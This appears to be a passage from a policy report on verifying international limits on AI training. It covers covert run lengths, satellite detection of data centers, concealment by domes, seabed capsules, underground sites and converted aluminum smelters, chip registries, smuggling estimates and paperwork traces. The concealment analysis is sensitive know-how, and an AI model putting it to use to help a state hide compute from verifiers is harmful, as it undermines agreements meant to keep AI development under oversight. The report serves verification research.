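Developers have a reason to keep runs short, because chips and training methods improve so quickly that a developer who starts later can overtake one who started early. Suppose a developer needs the model by a certain date, and the useful computation it can buy per day grows at a continuous rate of g per year. Starting later leaves fewer days for training but makes each of them more productive. The developer gets the most useful computation by that date if the run lasts 1/g years.

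Epoch AI estimates that each year better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given result threefold, and chips deliver 1.35 times as much computation per dollar. Together these make about a fourfold annual improvement, so g is roughly 1.4 and the longest sensible run is 8.6 months. Epoch's range is 6 to 14 months. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* gives a lower limit of four and a half months because it also counts growing budgets. Epoch leaves these out, reasoning that a developer can add newly bought chips to a run already under way.

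Epoch AI also found that the largest language-model runs have grown longer by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, and projected that they would reach the limit around 2027. The six runs above cast some doubt on that projection. GPT-3 took 15 days in 2020 and GPT-4 took 95, but Grok 3 took no longer than GPT-4 despite coming two years later.

The limit would constrain a cheat much less than it constrains a company, because it depends on rapid progress, which an agreement is supposed to slow. If chip tracking kept the cheat from buying better hardware, and research restrictions held improvements in methods to 1.5-fold a year, the longest sensible run would be about two and a half years. A year-long covert run is therefore quite plausible, though no developer of a leading model is known to have attempted one. The main drawback for the cheat would be that a longer run gives others more time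 in which they might discover the site (see "How much warning does the construction phase buy?").

### One run or a whole program

The formula gives the time for a single successful run. Before that run, a developer normally trains many smaller models to test ideas, prepares data and makes some failed attempts. Denain and Wu estimated how much of the research computing spending at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai went to the final training runs of released models. They took OpenAI's total for 2024 from press reports, and the totals for MiniMax and Z.ai, both Chinese companies, from stock-market filings.

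| Developer | Spending on research computing | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |

All three companies rented most of their chips, so their spending is a reasonable guide to chip time. If a covert program did all its work on one cluster, divided the time in the same proportions, and spent 30 days on the final run, the cluster would run for four to ten months in total.

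The figure could well be lower for a state that cheats. The three companies were developing several models at once, and excluding MiniMax's video models lowers its share to about 12%. A state that wanted one model could skip much of the exploration and copy published methods. For this reason, Denain and Wu expected companies behind the leaders to devote a larger share to final runs, but they consider the evidence inconclusive because MiniMax fits that pattern and Z.ai doesn't.

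A cheat could also do much of the preparation legally. Most experiments are far smaller than the final run, and an agreement that bans only large runs would permit them at declared facilities. The secret site would then need to operate only for the final run. Scher and colleagues' proposal would make this harder, since it requires monitoring of runs of 10^22 FLOP or more and restricts some kinds of research outright.

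Reinforcement learning can lengthen the final run considerably. In this later stage, the model attempts tasks such as writing code or solving science problems, and the software adjusts the model according to the results. The chips run less efficiently than in the first stage because they spend much of their time generating these attempts. Denain and Wu assume that the chips reach at most 20% of their theoretical speed.

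Suppose a developer with 100,000 H100s divides a run of 10^26 FLOP equally between pretraining and reinforcement learning. At 40% utilization, pretraining takes about two weeks. If reinforcement learning achieves only 10%, it takes another eight weeks, so the whole run lasts 72 days instead of the 29 it would take at 40% throughout.

A cheat might skip the first stage by starting from an existing model. The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted therefore sets a separate, lower limit for further training of finished models. Koopmanschap and Barten list this limit as 10^23 FLOP, which about 100 H100s could reach in a month.

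A model is useful only if someone runs it after training, and companies devote a large part of their chips to this. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent $2.7 billion on computing to serve its models and $4.1 billion on computing for research and training. A covert program would have no paying customers, but a state that took the risk of training a secret model would presumably want many copies of it working on research or military problems. It could run them on the hidden cluster for years, or move the finished model to declared data centers and disguise the work as permitted use.

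## What can be seen from above while a site is being built?

Satellite images can reveal a large construction site within weeks of the first ground clearing. They usually can't show that the site will be a data center until workers install the cooling equipment and backup generators. On the 18-month schedule for a 100-megawatt site, they do this in the last five months. An analyst searching a whole country may therefore not recognize the data center until it is nearly ready.

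### From bare ground to running chips

The resolution of a satellite image is the width of ground that one pixel covers. The European Space Agency gives away its Sentinel-2 satellite images at a resolution of ten meters, enough to make out fields and large roofs but not trucks. Companies such as Airbus and Vantor sell much sharper images for roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer.

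Krawec's Federation of American Scientists report divides construction into eight visible stages. She gives image resolutions for particular features but not for every stage, so some rows below instead use the kind of image that showed the stage in her case study.

| Stage | What appears | Image needed |
|---|---|---|
| Site clearing | Bare earth, fences, a perimeter road | Free, 10 meters |
| Planning of the data halls | Outlines of the halls on the ground | Commercial, about 1 meter or better |
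| Foundations | A dark base layer, then pale concrete slabs | Commercial, about 1 meter or better |
| Steel frame | Thin metal supports on the slabs | Commercial, about 1 meter or better |
| Roof | A large, flat, pale surface | Free, 10 meters |
| Cladding | Outer walls | Commercial, about 1 meter or better |
| Cooling and substations | Boxes with fans, transformers, steel frames for cables | 50 centimeters, or 30 to count small fans |
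| Commissioning | Spinning fans, heat | Very sharp commercial images, or thermal images |

The first stage of construction, clearing the land, is easy to detect. Janosov, in *Quantifying Vegetation Loss Around the Largest U.S. Data Centers*, used free Sentinel-2 images and found a clear break at the start of construction at 19 sites. At 14 of them, a standard measure of green vegetation fell substantially, and the loss stopped at the edge of the site. But Janosov already knew where the data centers were, and the method relies on vegetation loss, so it would work less well in a desert or an old factory yard.

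Parts of a large campus can be at different stages of construction at the same time. An entry in Epoch AI's satellite explorer for *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, the Indiana site, describes two buildings with finished roofs where workers were still installing the generators and cooling, while the land for the next 14 buildings was bare. An observer can guess the purpose of the bare land from the buildings next to it. A state that puts up only one building for a covert training run gives no such clue.

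Photographs of a data center's foundations can show the planned layout of the racks. Krawec thinks an analyst could count the planned rows and estimate the site's capacity from them, which becomes impossible once the roof is on. If a site arouses suspicion only later, an analyst can still look back at how it was built, because image companies keep archives and sell old pictures more readily than new ones.

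### The steel that wasn't there

Krawec tested this on the 100-megawatt site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. The developer, Khazna, planned 20 halls of 5 megawatts each on 100,000 square meters of land.

Her earliest image dates from May 3, 2024, five months before Khazna announced the project. It shows two fenced construction yards with vehicles, building materials and some white storage units. A housing development was going up just to the east, so anyone who came across this picture would probably have guessed that the yards were for more houses, not a data center.

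By October 14, a free Sentinel-2 image showed the outline of the site and a dark line of disturbed earth. The next day Khazna correctly announced that it had broken ground. A sharper image from November showed that the dark line was the beginning of a paved road.

On April 21, 2025, Khazna announced that the "steel structures" were complete, but an image from April 3 shows unfinished foundations, with long stretches of bare ground at the eastern end. In late May and June, workers were still laying pale slabs over a dark layer that was probably asphalt or waterproofing. On August 22, four months after the announcement, the metal frame was only nearing completion, and the eastern end was still bare slab. Krawec says Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but she thinks it more likely that the company was being optimistic or wanted to appear ahead of schedule.

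Eight free images over 18 months were enough to catch a company overstating its progress. A state hiding a site would instead falsely claim that nothing was being built or that the building was for something else. Overhead images can easily disprove the first claim, but the second is much harder to disprove, as the picture from May 2024 shows.

Krawec's series also has a gap of four and a half months between its November and April images, which is longer than xAI took to build its entire Memphis cluster. A government would order images far more often, but cloud can spoil them. *Coverage Biases in High-Resolution Satellite Imagery* (2025) cites one study which found that more frequent Sentinel-2 passes don't necessarily produce more cloud-free images, and another which found that combining several satellites helps considerably. Radar satellites work through cloud and at night, though their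 images are harder to interpret. A few cloudy weeks make little difference when a building takes a year, but would matter more for something like Meta's tents, which went up in eight weeks.

### Telling a data center from a warehouse

A data hall is a very large, flat-roofed building, and so is a warehouse. Krawec offers a rule of thumb: if only trucks and loading areas surround the building, it is probably a warehouse. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish an AI data center from warehouses and factories:

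- **Cooling equipment.** Rectangular units with fans on top stand around the building or on its roof, because the chips produce more heat than indoor equipment can remove.
- **Backup generators.** These are usually diesel engines in identical boxes, lined up along the walls.
- **A substation.** In the United States this is usually a gray slab with transformers and cables in the open. In China a plain rectangular building often covers it, and only the cables coming out give it away.

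For the first year or so, a data center being built on open ground looks much like any other big industrial project, because builders generally add the cooling and generators after the roof. A substation can come earlier, but a factory needs one too.

An analyst can sometimes identify a data center by recognizing the builder's usual design. After the New York Times reported on new Amazon data centers in Mississippi, Epoch AI's researchers searched Madison County by eye, found a large area of freshly cleared land, and matched the buildings there to an Amazon site they knew in Indiana. While looking for one of Meta's data centers in an Ohio business park, they also happened to find one belonging to Amazon and one belonging to Microsoft. But both searches began with public information about the general location. A state building one secret site also has good reason to avoid a familiar design,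 while a company that builds dozens of data centers has no reason to change its design each time.

The largest known data center by power lacks the most useful of the three signs, external cooling infrastructure. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* notes that the site has none, like many of Amazon's, even though its computing equipment draws more than 1,000 megawatts. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as companies pack more power into each building, but it already works at this scale, and a state could copy it to help conceal a data center.

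A confirmed data center may not be used for AI. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) describes a program trained to separate AI data centers from others using disclosed facts such as power capacity, how much power each rack draws and whether liquid cools the chips. The paper treats the program's output as a way to screen sites for further research, not as proof of what they are used for. The racks and much of the cooling system are indoors, so an analyst with only satellite images would have less information than the program did.

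### Estimating power from fans

In late 2024, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images are of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power, because the number, type and power consumption of the chips are hard to determine from outside. Krawec, who summarizes their argument, agrees that images can't show the chips, but thinks images can still confirm construction progress and support a rough estimate of capacity.

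Epoch AI has since shown that power at least is easier to estimate than Heim and Pilz suggested. Nearly all the electricity that enters a data center turns into heat, so the cooling system's capacity indicates how much power the designers expected the equipment to use. Epoch AI first identifies the type of cooling and counts the units and their fans. It then estimates each unit's capacity from its size and fans, using a statistical model based on the specifications of hundreds of products. The power of the computing equipment follows from

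computing power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead accounts for heat from lighting and power supplies. To get the power of the whole site, Epoch AI multiplies the result by 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies and by 1.4 for most others.

Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers on one building at a Google data center in Omaha, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and used the model to estimate a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. This estimate can be checked against a permit document, which listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, or about 212 megawatts by the industry's usual conversion.

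According to the product specifications, a site's real capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the estimate, depending on how the owner runs the equipment. Where Epoch AI had another figure to compare with, such as a known number of chips, its estimates fell between 77% and 118% of that figure. It expects its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the real capacity about 80% of the time. It adjusted the model to fit the comparison sites, so errors at new sites may be somewhat larger.

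Misidentifying the equipment can cause much bigger errors. Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, an implausible amount for a building of that size.

Heim and Pilz's doubts about chips remain valid. Epoch AI usually infers the type of chip from who owns the site and what that company was buying at the time, which wouldn't work if the owner were unknown. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) reports that chips deliver about 1.6 times more computation per watt each year. Two identical buildings with chips three years apart in age could therefore differ fourfold in computing capacity. This uncertainty is larger than the usual error in the power estimate, and sharper images will not reduce it.

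Timing is a bigger problem for a verifier watching construction, because the method works only once the cooling equipment is in place. Before then, an analyst has only the area of the buildings, any power equipment that has arrived, and perhaps the rows of racks marked on the foundations.

### Counting turbines in Memphis

Power equipment can reveal a lot about a site. Gas turbines are easy to recognize from above by their round exhaust stacks and square air filters. A photograph taken from a small plane on March 31, 2025, showed 35 of them at xAI's site in Memphis, where the company had permission for 15. Local people complained, and xAI began to remove the extra turbines. In July it received approval for 15 permanent ones, and a satellite image from October showed 12.

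The violation was discovered because someone already had concerns about the site and arranged a flight over it. Krawec says a satellite image would have worked as well. That matters for an agreement between rivals because a state can close its airspace to foreign planes but can't stop satellites from passing overhead.

Krawec also used the site to show how a known figure can help estimate an unknown one. Satellite images showed a new substation about as big as the one the local utility had already listed at 150 megawatts. This suggested another 150 megawatts, which the utility confirmed in May 2025. Epoch AI's estimate from the cooling equipment was much less precise, at 200 to 500 megawatts.

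### Heat from a working site

Thermal satellites measure infrared radiation, which shows which equipment is warm. In March 2026 the British company SatVu launched HotSat-2, a thermal satellite with a resolution of 3.5 meters, fine enough to distinguish individual buildings and large cooling units. In *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion*, SatVu tells investors that it can establish, without relying on the owner's word, when a data center starts operating.

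SatVu (2025), a company that sells thermal satellite imagery, published its best-known example, an image showing warm cooling systems and substations at a large data center in Rockdale, Texas. The site mines bitcoin, so the image also illustrates a weakness of the method, since heat alone can't show that a data center is training AI. Payload, a space-industry newsletter, notes that the image came from the company's first satellite, whose camera later failed.

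Ordinary images sometimes provide the same information. A satellite camera records different colors at slightly different moments, so a spinning fan leaves colored smears. In its entry for *CoreWeave Chester VA*, Epoch AI used these smears to conclude that one of the buildings there was running.

Both methods detect a site only once its cooling is working, at the end of construction. A verifier can use them to learn that a known site has become dangerous, but if they provide the first evidence of a site, the verifier has lost the advantage of watching its construction.

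### The size at which satellites start to miss sites

The only reported test of how small a data center can be and still be found by satellite used a classifier that Joshua Clymer built in 2025. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it identified every site in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. One of the four was a small university cluster.

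Much of the field's confidence depends on this limit, but the evidence for it is thin. Koopmanschap and Barten don't report how many sites the sample contained, so the perfect score above 10 megawatts could come from hundreds of data centers or only a few. They also don't report false alarms, and a classifier that labeled every large building a data center would miss none but be useless for a search. None of the missed sites was between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the real limit could also be well below 10.

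Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their limit rests on this single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. But they also give a physical reason for the limit. Smaller sites need more ordinary equipment to remove their heat.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Outdoor cooling | How unusual it looks | Satellite detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 100 MW | Many cooling towers or large chiller plants | Very unusual | Works; concealment is difficult but possible |
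| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chiller plants | Unusual on such a small building | Mostly works unless the owner hides the site |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Central chillers serve 3% of US commercial buildings | Mostly fails |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Similar units serve 43% of US commercial buildings | Fails |

The important difference is between 10,000 and 1,000 H100-equivalents, because cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts. A data center with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs about 2,000 square meters of floor. A row of large towers beside such a small building stands out, because only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower. A data center with 1,000 uses a tenth of the power, so ordinary chillers are enough.

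Scher and colleagues reach a similar view, though they did not test it. They rate satellites and aircraft as very useful for finding clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, somewhat useful at 1,000, and not useful at 100.

These limits will shift as chips improve, because detection by satellite depends on power and heat. If computation per watt continues to grow 1.6-fold a year, a 10-megawatt site will hold the equivalent of about 25,000 H100s in two years. Under an agreement that limits computation, a site at the limit would then need less and less power, until satellites could not detect even a site well over the limit.

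Amazon's design also makes data centers harder to identify from above. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on cooling equipment as the main sign of a 10-megawatt site, but Amazon's New Carlisle site, which is a hundred times that size, has no such equipment.

### How many innocent sites there are

A verifier searching for one illegal data center has to sort through all the legal ones. Pilz and Heim estimated in 2023 that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts, with 70% confidence. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that this is probably an undercount because it misses many company-owned and Chinese facilities. The estimate also predates most of the AI construction boom. Including all data centers above 0.1 megawatts raises it to between 10,000 and 30,000.

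In *How we identified 500+ planned data centers*, the data firm Cleanview describes finding more than 500 planned data centers in the United States alone. It reports that developers often hide behind shell companies for as long as they can, as Meta did with "Wildcat LLC". Secrecy about a building's owner is therefore normal commercial behavior and weak evidence of a violation.

China's national plan, "East Data, West Computing", moves much of the country's computing to large sites in the west. Hanso (2025), in *More Than Meets the AI*, reports that in 2023, a year into the plan, China had 633 large and very large data centers, 14 national supercomputing centers and 60 "intelligent computing centers". By 2024 the plan had attracted 43.5 billion yuan in direct investment. A covert site would be surrounded by similar buildings that have an official explanation.

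Bitcoin mines also make AI data centers harder to identify, since they too are halls full of hot computers. American officials have identified 137 of them, with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts. The largest use up to 500 megawatts each.

Epoch AI's database is the best indication of what outsiders can achieve. It covers 96 AI data centers with 15.1 gigawatts of computing power. Epoch AI estimates that, as of December 3, 2026, these hold 46% of the world's working AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence range of 30 to 79%. Older accounts give much lower figures. For example, Koopmanschap and Barten use an earlier version of the database that covered 15% of chips.

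Outsiders haven't necessarily failed to find the other half, because Epoch AI concentrates on the largest sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024. But Epoch AI also says some sites are too obscure to appear in any news report or database, and that many sites below 100 megawatts could together hold a significant amount of computing. It generally finds sites through company announcements, news, other databases, social media and its own earlier research, then examines them using satellite images and permits. Nobody has published a comparable result for a search that starts from images alone. Krawec describes automatic detection as still mostly an idea, partly because other industrial sites look similar to data centers.

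A government could afford to photograph everything and hire more analysts. It would still face hundreds of legitimate projects for every possible violation, so even a small error rate would produce many more false alarms than real finds (see "How much warning does the construction phase buy?").

### What a hidden site cannot hide

All this assumes that the builder isn't trying to hide. A state running a covert program would try to, and concealment usually slows construction because it rules out the fastest methods, such as xAI's open-air rows of rented generators. A secret builder has to bring equipment in gradually, put it under cover and use fewer contractors. But a disguised site still needs power and has to get rid of as much heat as an undisguised one.

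The simplest way to hide construction is to cover it. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Closer Look at China's Missile Silo Construction* reports that China placed inflatable domes over missile silos under construction, although a commercial radar satellite could detect some of the structures beneath one. A dome might cover a 2,000-square-meter building for a 10-megawatt data center, but not something the size of Ajman.

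Teague and colleagues calculate that an underwater site for 100,000 H100-equivalents would draw 150 or perhaps 200 megawatts, about 70 for the chips alone and the rest for servers and network equipment. At 2 megawatts per capsule, the builder would need 75 to 100 capsules spread over 1.7 to 9 hectares of seabed. The most powerful comparable site, a partly submerged one near Shanghai, was running at 2.3 megawatts in May 2026.

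Repairs are the main difficulty with putting a data center on the seabed. The sea removes the heat, and existing submarine cables can carry gigawatts of power. But hardware often fails during large training runs, and many failures require someone to unplug a cable or clean a connector, which nobody can do inside a sealed capsule underwater. The builder would have to install a lot of spare equipment or keep raising capsules to the surface. Teague and colleagues expect this to make the project much slower and more expensive, but they don't estimate by how much.

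Once running, the site would be very hard to find. To see whether its heat would show at the surface, Teague and colleagues took the worst case for the builder, with 200 megawatts released into a strip of water 100 meters wide and mixing through the top 10 meters. They allowed the surface to warm by 0.3°C, which is within normal variation. The current needed to carry the heat away is

200 million watts ÷ (4 million joules per cubic meter per °C × 0.3°C × 100 m × 10 m) ≈ 0.17 meters per second

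Coastal currents are usually much faster than that. In a calm bay or lake, the water would warm by 0.7 to 2.4°C, so the builder would have to avoid the sheltered places where construction is easiest.

Sound offers a slightly better chance of detection. The transformers hum at 100 or 120 hertz, and a floating microphone might pick this up from 5 to 20 kilometers away. The microphone would usually have to be inside the other state's territorial waters, which extend 22 kilometers from the coast. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations produce the same hum, so the listener would need a sonar survey of the seabed to confirm the source. The shipyards and cable ships that the builder needs remain a better clue.

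**Underground.** A mine or excavated cavern is more practical, because technicians can walk in and replace parts. Scher and Thiergart warn that methods for detecting underground construction may not be able to distinguish a data center from anything else. Ground sensors might pick up vibrations from the cooling equipment, but Koopmanschap and Barten note that the sensors have to be near the site, so inspectors can use them to confirm a suspicion but not to search a country, and that the owner can dampen the vibrations.

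Power is a better clue. A site with 100,000 H100s needs about 130 megawatts, and Scher and colleagues observe that even free satellite images show the transmission lines for facilities of that kind. A builder could bury the lines, but this would take a long time and the trench would be visible. Generating the power on site would avoid the need for lines. Scher and Thiergart point out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce electricity on this scale, so a military program might have a suitable source. The site would still have to release its heat through vents, cooling towers or a nearby body of water.

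The hardest data center to detect from above is one in a building with an innocent reason to use a lot of power. An aluminum smelter already has a large hall, a substation and transmission lines for hundreds of megawatts, and it is expected to give off heat. A state that quietly replaced the smelting equipment with chips would skip the clearing, foundations, steel and roof, the stages that satellites show best. Hiding a data center this way wouldn't slow construction at all. The closest precedent is xAI's four-month conversion of an existing building in Memphis.

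An aluminum smelter converted into a data center would need cooling equipment that a working smelter doesn't, and it would stop receiving ore and shipping metal. But an analyst would have to be watching that particular plant closely to notice. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might visit every aluminum smelter to check that nobody has converted it, since they say a data center is immediately obvious from inside.

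This is feasible for smelters because few industries use that much electricity, and all of them need power lines that show up in satellite images. It is much less feasible for smaller clusters, because at 10 megawatts inspectors would also have to consider paper mills, chemical plants, large hospitals and university campuses. Baker and colleagues also raise the possibility that a declared data center could contain a hidden room of undeclared chips. A list of factories would not cover this case, and the data center's declared use would explain its cooling, generators and substation.

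## What do chip deliveries, grid records and people reveal that images do not?

A data center inside a converted smelter may still look like a smelter from above, but it needs thousands of AI chips, and nearly all advanced chips come from a few companies. Some researchers therefore want verifiers to track chips from the factory and rely less on finding buildings. A hidden site also leaves records and witnesses, because people have to order its transformers, approve its power supply and install its cooling.

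### Why follow chips instead of buildings

Scher and Thiergart argue for this in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, mainly because a state might succeed in hiding the buildings. It could split a large cluster into sites of 5,000 chips, each drawing about 6 megawatts, the power used by 5,500 American homes. They think a state that already had the chips could conceal each of these sites.

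How much this matters depends on the agreement's limit on training compute. At 40% of their peak speed, 5,000 H100s complete about 6 × 10^25 FLOP in a year, so a single site of that size could exceed a limit of 10^24 or 10^25 FLOP. A run of 10^27 FLOP would need about 16 such sites working together for a year, which is harder to arrange (see "What if no new data center is needed?").

Scher and Thiergart also argue that chips are closer to what an agreement restricts. They cite a 2024 Goldman Sachs estimate that more than 80% of data centers' electricity went to work other than AI. Inspectors who started from a list of large data centers would spend much of their time at sites with no AI chips, including some that run classified government networks. AI's share of the electricity has surely grown since 2024. Tracking chips would also only partly solve the secrecy problem, because armed forces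 buy AI chips too, and inspectors would have to ask for access to the same classified buildings.

Their remaining reason is that so few factories can make the chips. This is convincing for chips from Taiwan but much less so for chips from China, as the figures below show. They recommend monitoring both data center construction and chips, and expect chip tracking to be more reliable between rival states.

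### How a chip registry would work

An AI chip holds one or more processors and several stacks of high-bandwidth memory side by side in one package. TSMC dominates both processor manufacturing and packaging. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory in quantity for leading chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 factories that matter for AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the parties could halt chip production if tracking failed. They also expect a secret chip factory to be larger and easier to find than the data centers it supplied.

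A registry would give each chip an identity at the factory and record every change of owner and location until the chip is destroyed. The steps would be roughly these:

1. **Production.** Inspectors count chips as they leave testing and packaging. They can compare the total with the processors and memory stacks that went in, which Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* already estimates from outside for the main chip designers.
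2. **Sale.** Only registered buyers may receive chips, and they need permission to resell them.
3. **Installation.** Inspectors count the chips when they arrive at a declared facility, and cameras check that none leave.
4. **Later checks.** Inspectors return to count again, or the chips report their own location.

A chip can prove roughly where it is by answering signals from several servers at known places. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within a thousandth of a second must be less than 150 kilometers from the server. The chip signs its answer with a secret key, and anyone who extracts that key can answer from somewhere else. Scher and Thiergart therefore think this method needs better chip security first, whereas physical counts of chips could start immediately.

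The period between a chip's sale and its installation needs the most attention. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, vendors such as Nvidia record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a company that assembles servers. The final owner receives the chips later, and installing them can take further weeks or months. A registry based on vendors' sales figures would not show where the chips were during that time.

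None of this would be unusual as regulation. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes the registry in Plan A, a proposed agreement between the United States and China. Factories, buyers and data centers would have to register and accept inspections. The essay compares this with American rules for addictive medicines and notes that chips have fewer manufacturers to supervise. It also reports that in January 2026 the United States began requiring chipmakers to check the identity of their customers and their customers' customers, as part of a policy for selling certain chips to China.

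### A million missing chips

Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate that about a million chips are unaccounted for starts from Epoch AI's ownership figures. Epoch AI takes the chips vendors say they sold and assigns them to owners using company statements, analysts' estimates and press reports. It traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to a named company. Of the other 4.5 million, Chinese companies as a group had 1.12 million, and smaller companies and unknown buyers had the rest.

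Koopmanschap and Barten relied on judgment to get from 4.5 million to a million. Elsewhere, they write that "hundreds of thousands to millions" of chips have no known owner.

The figures are probably in H100-equivalents, although the paper calls them chips. Epoch AI's *Changelog* describes a correction of about a million H100-equivalents as 5% of the total, which implies a total of about 20 million. Nvidia's 2026 chips average nearly four H100-equivalents each, so a gap of a million H100-equivalents could be as few as 250,000 physical chips.

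Epoch AI made that correction on April 15, 2026, because it had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "other" group, which made the group about a million too large. Koopmanschap and Barten's low figure for China suggests that they used data from before April 30, when Epoch AI added smuggled chips. If their data also predate the April 15 correction, their figure of 4.5 million included an accounting error as large as the gap they were trying to estimate.

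Newer estimates locate chips by country. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* used customs records to estimate that 72% of the computing capacity sold since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. To identify the building, an outsider still needs something like Epoch AI's database of sites.

The gap may also be growing. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the capacity sold each quarter doubles every nine months. Nvidia alone should ship about 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, more than the total stock Koopmanschap and Barten started from. If the owners of 5% of those remain unknown, about another million will be unaccounted for by the end of the year.

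### How many chips smugglers have moved

American export controls are the closest thing to a real test of chip tracking. Since October 2022, they have barred companies from selling the most advanced chips to China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers still brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about a third of China's computing capacity.

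Publicly alleged cases account for almost 300,000 of these, and most of the allegations have not been proven in court. To estimate the rest, Epoch AI assumed that investigators detect about a quarter of all smuggling, a rate it based partly on tax evasion and corporate fraud. It made a separate estimate from the number of dealers in China and how much each sells. The two methods gave 530,000 and 700,000.

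Other estimates are lower but overlap. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, put the number for 2024 at 140,000 chips. An analyst at ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent estimates would be.

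The two largest alleged cases show where chips can escape:

- **Supermicro.** American prosecutors accuse employees of this server maker of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers through a front company. The indictment says that $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025 alone. At the average for the whole scheme, that is about 29,000 H100-equivalents, enough to complete 10^26 FLOP in a little over three months.
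- **Megaspeed.** This Singaporean cloud company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's own inventory of its sites came to only about 86,000. Nobody has proven where the other 50,000 went.

A routine chip count would have raised questions about Megaspeed early, which supports the case for a registry. Export controls never required such counts for every buyer. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) includes a draft rule that would at least require notification. Fortune (2025) reports that Washington asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, after concerns that servers might "suddenly move to another ship".

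Trade statistics can reveal smuggling too, but only if both countries publish them. For 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. The higher figure came from China's customs service, and a government that wanted to hide the imports would leave them out, which would remove the discrepancy.

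At 40% of peak speed, 660,000 H100s could complete 10^27 FLOP in six weeks, but no single cluster has that many. Some dealers handle a few dozen chips a month, and one told the New York Times that companies order 200 or 300 at a time. To gather that many, a state would have to buy or seize chips from many owners, who would then know that something was going on.

### Chips that no foreign company sold

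Sales records from Nvidia and other foreign sellers don't include Huawei's chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 AI chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. The 2026 chips would have the computing power of about 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's output. TrendForce summarizes a report with a "highly optimistic" case of two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027.

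Huawei's output is less than 4% of Nvidia's, but that is still more than enough for a covert training run. A year-long run of 10^27 FLOP needs 79,000 H100s, which is equivalent to about 9% of Huawei's 2026 production. In practice, a state would have to divert somewhat more, because Huawei's software uses the hardware less efficiently, and CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* cites a finding by DeepSeek researchers that the Ascend 910C achieves 60% of an H100's performance.

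Memory is the main limit on Huawei's output, so outsiders can use it to roughly estimate that output. Epoch AI arrived at 1.5 million chips by adding up the memory available for each type. About a third of the chips would use foreign memory, either stockpiled before export controls tightened or smuggled since. Many of the processors in Huawei's leading 2025 chip also came from TSMC. Components can therefore get out of the narrow part of the supply chain just as finished chips can, and a registry that starts with finished chips would miss them.

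Chinese factories make the remaining chips, and foreigners can only roughly estimate how many. Federal Reserve (2026) figures on Chinese computing capacity are lower bounds because much of the country's infrastructure is opaque. A chip registry would need inspectors inside SMIC, which makes Huawei's processors, and CXMT, Huawei's main domestic memory supplier. Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would require any factory whose output inspectors can't track to stop producing. Without access to the Chinese factories, chip tracking would work well against an American violation but poorly against a Chinese one.

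### What the paperwork shows, and who can hide it

Even a state with its own chips has to build a data center. The table lists the main records an ordinary project produces, based on the 18-month schedule for a 100-megawatt site with its own power.

| Trace | When it appears | Who holds it | Could the state withhold it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid application | Before ground clearing, often by years | Grid operator | Yes |
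| Turbine and transformer orders | Month 0 or earlier | Manufacturers | Only if all suppliers are domestic |
| Air and building permits | Around month 0 | Local or national authorities | Yes |
| Public tenders | Before each purchase | Buyer or procurement portal | Yes |
| Job advertisements | Builders from month 0, operators near the end | Employers and job sites | Mostly |
| Completion filing | About three months before the chips run | Local government | Yes |
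| Workers and suppliers who talk | Any time after planning starts | The people themselves | Not reliably |

**Grid applications.** An application for 100 megawatts is the earliest formal sign of a large site, but also one of the least specific, because so many applications are speculative. A site with its own generators may not apply at all. Parshall notes that the evidence is then found in the power plant's energy balance instead of at the electricity meter. If a plant burns enough fuel to generate 300 megawatts but sends only 200 to the grid, something on the premises is using the difference. Detecting this use requires fuel and output records, which a state could easily classify.

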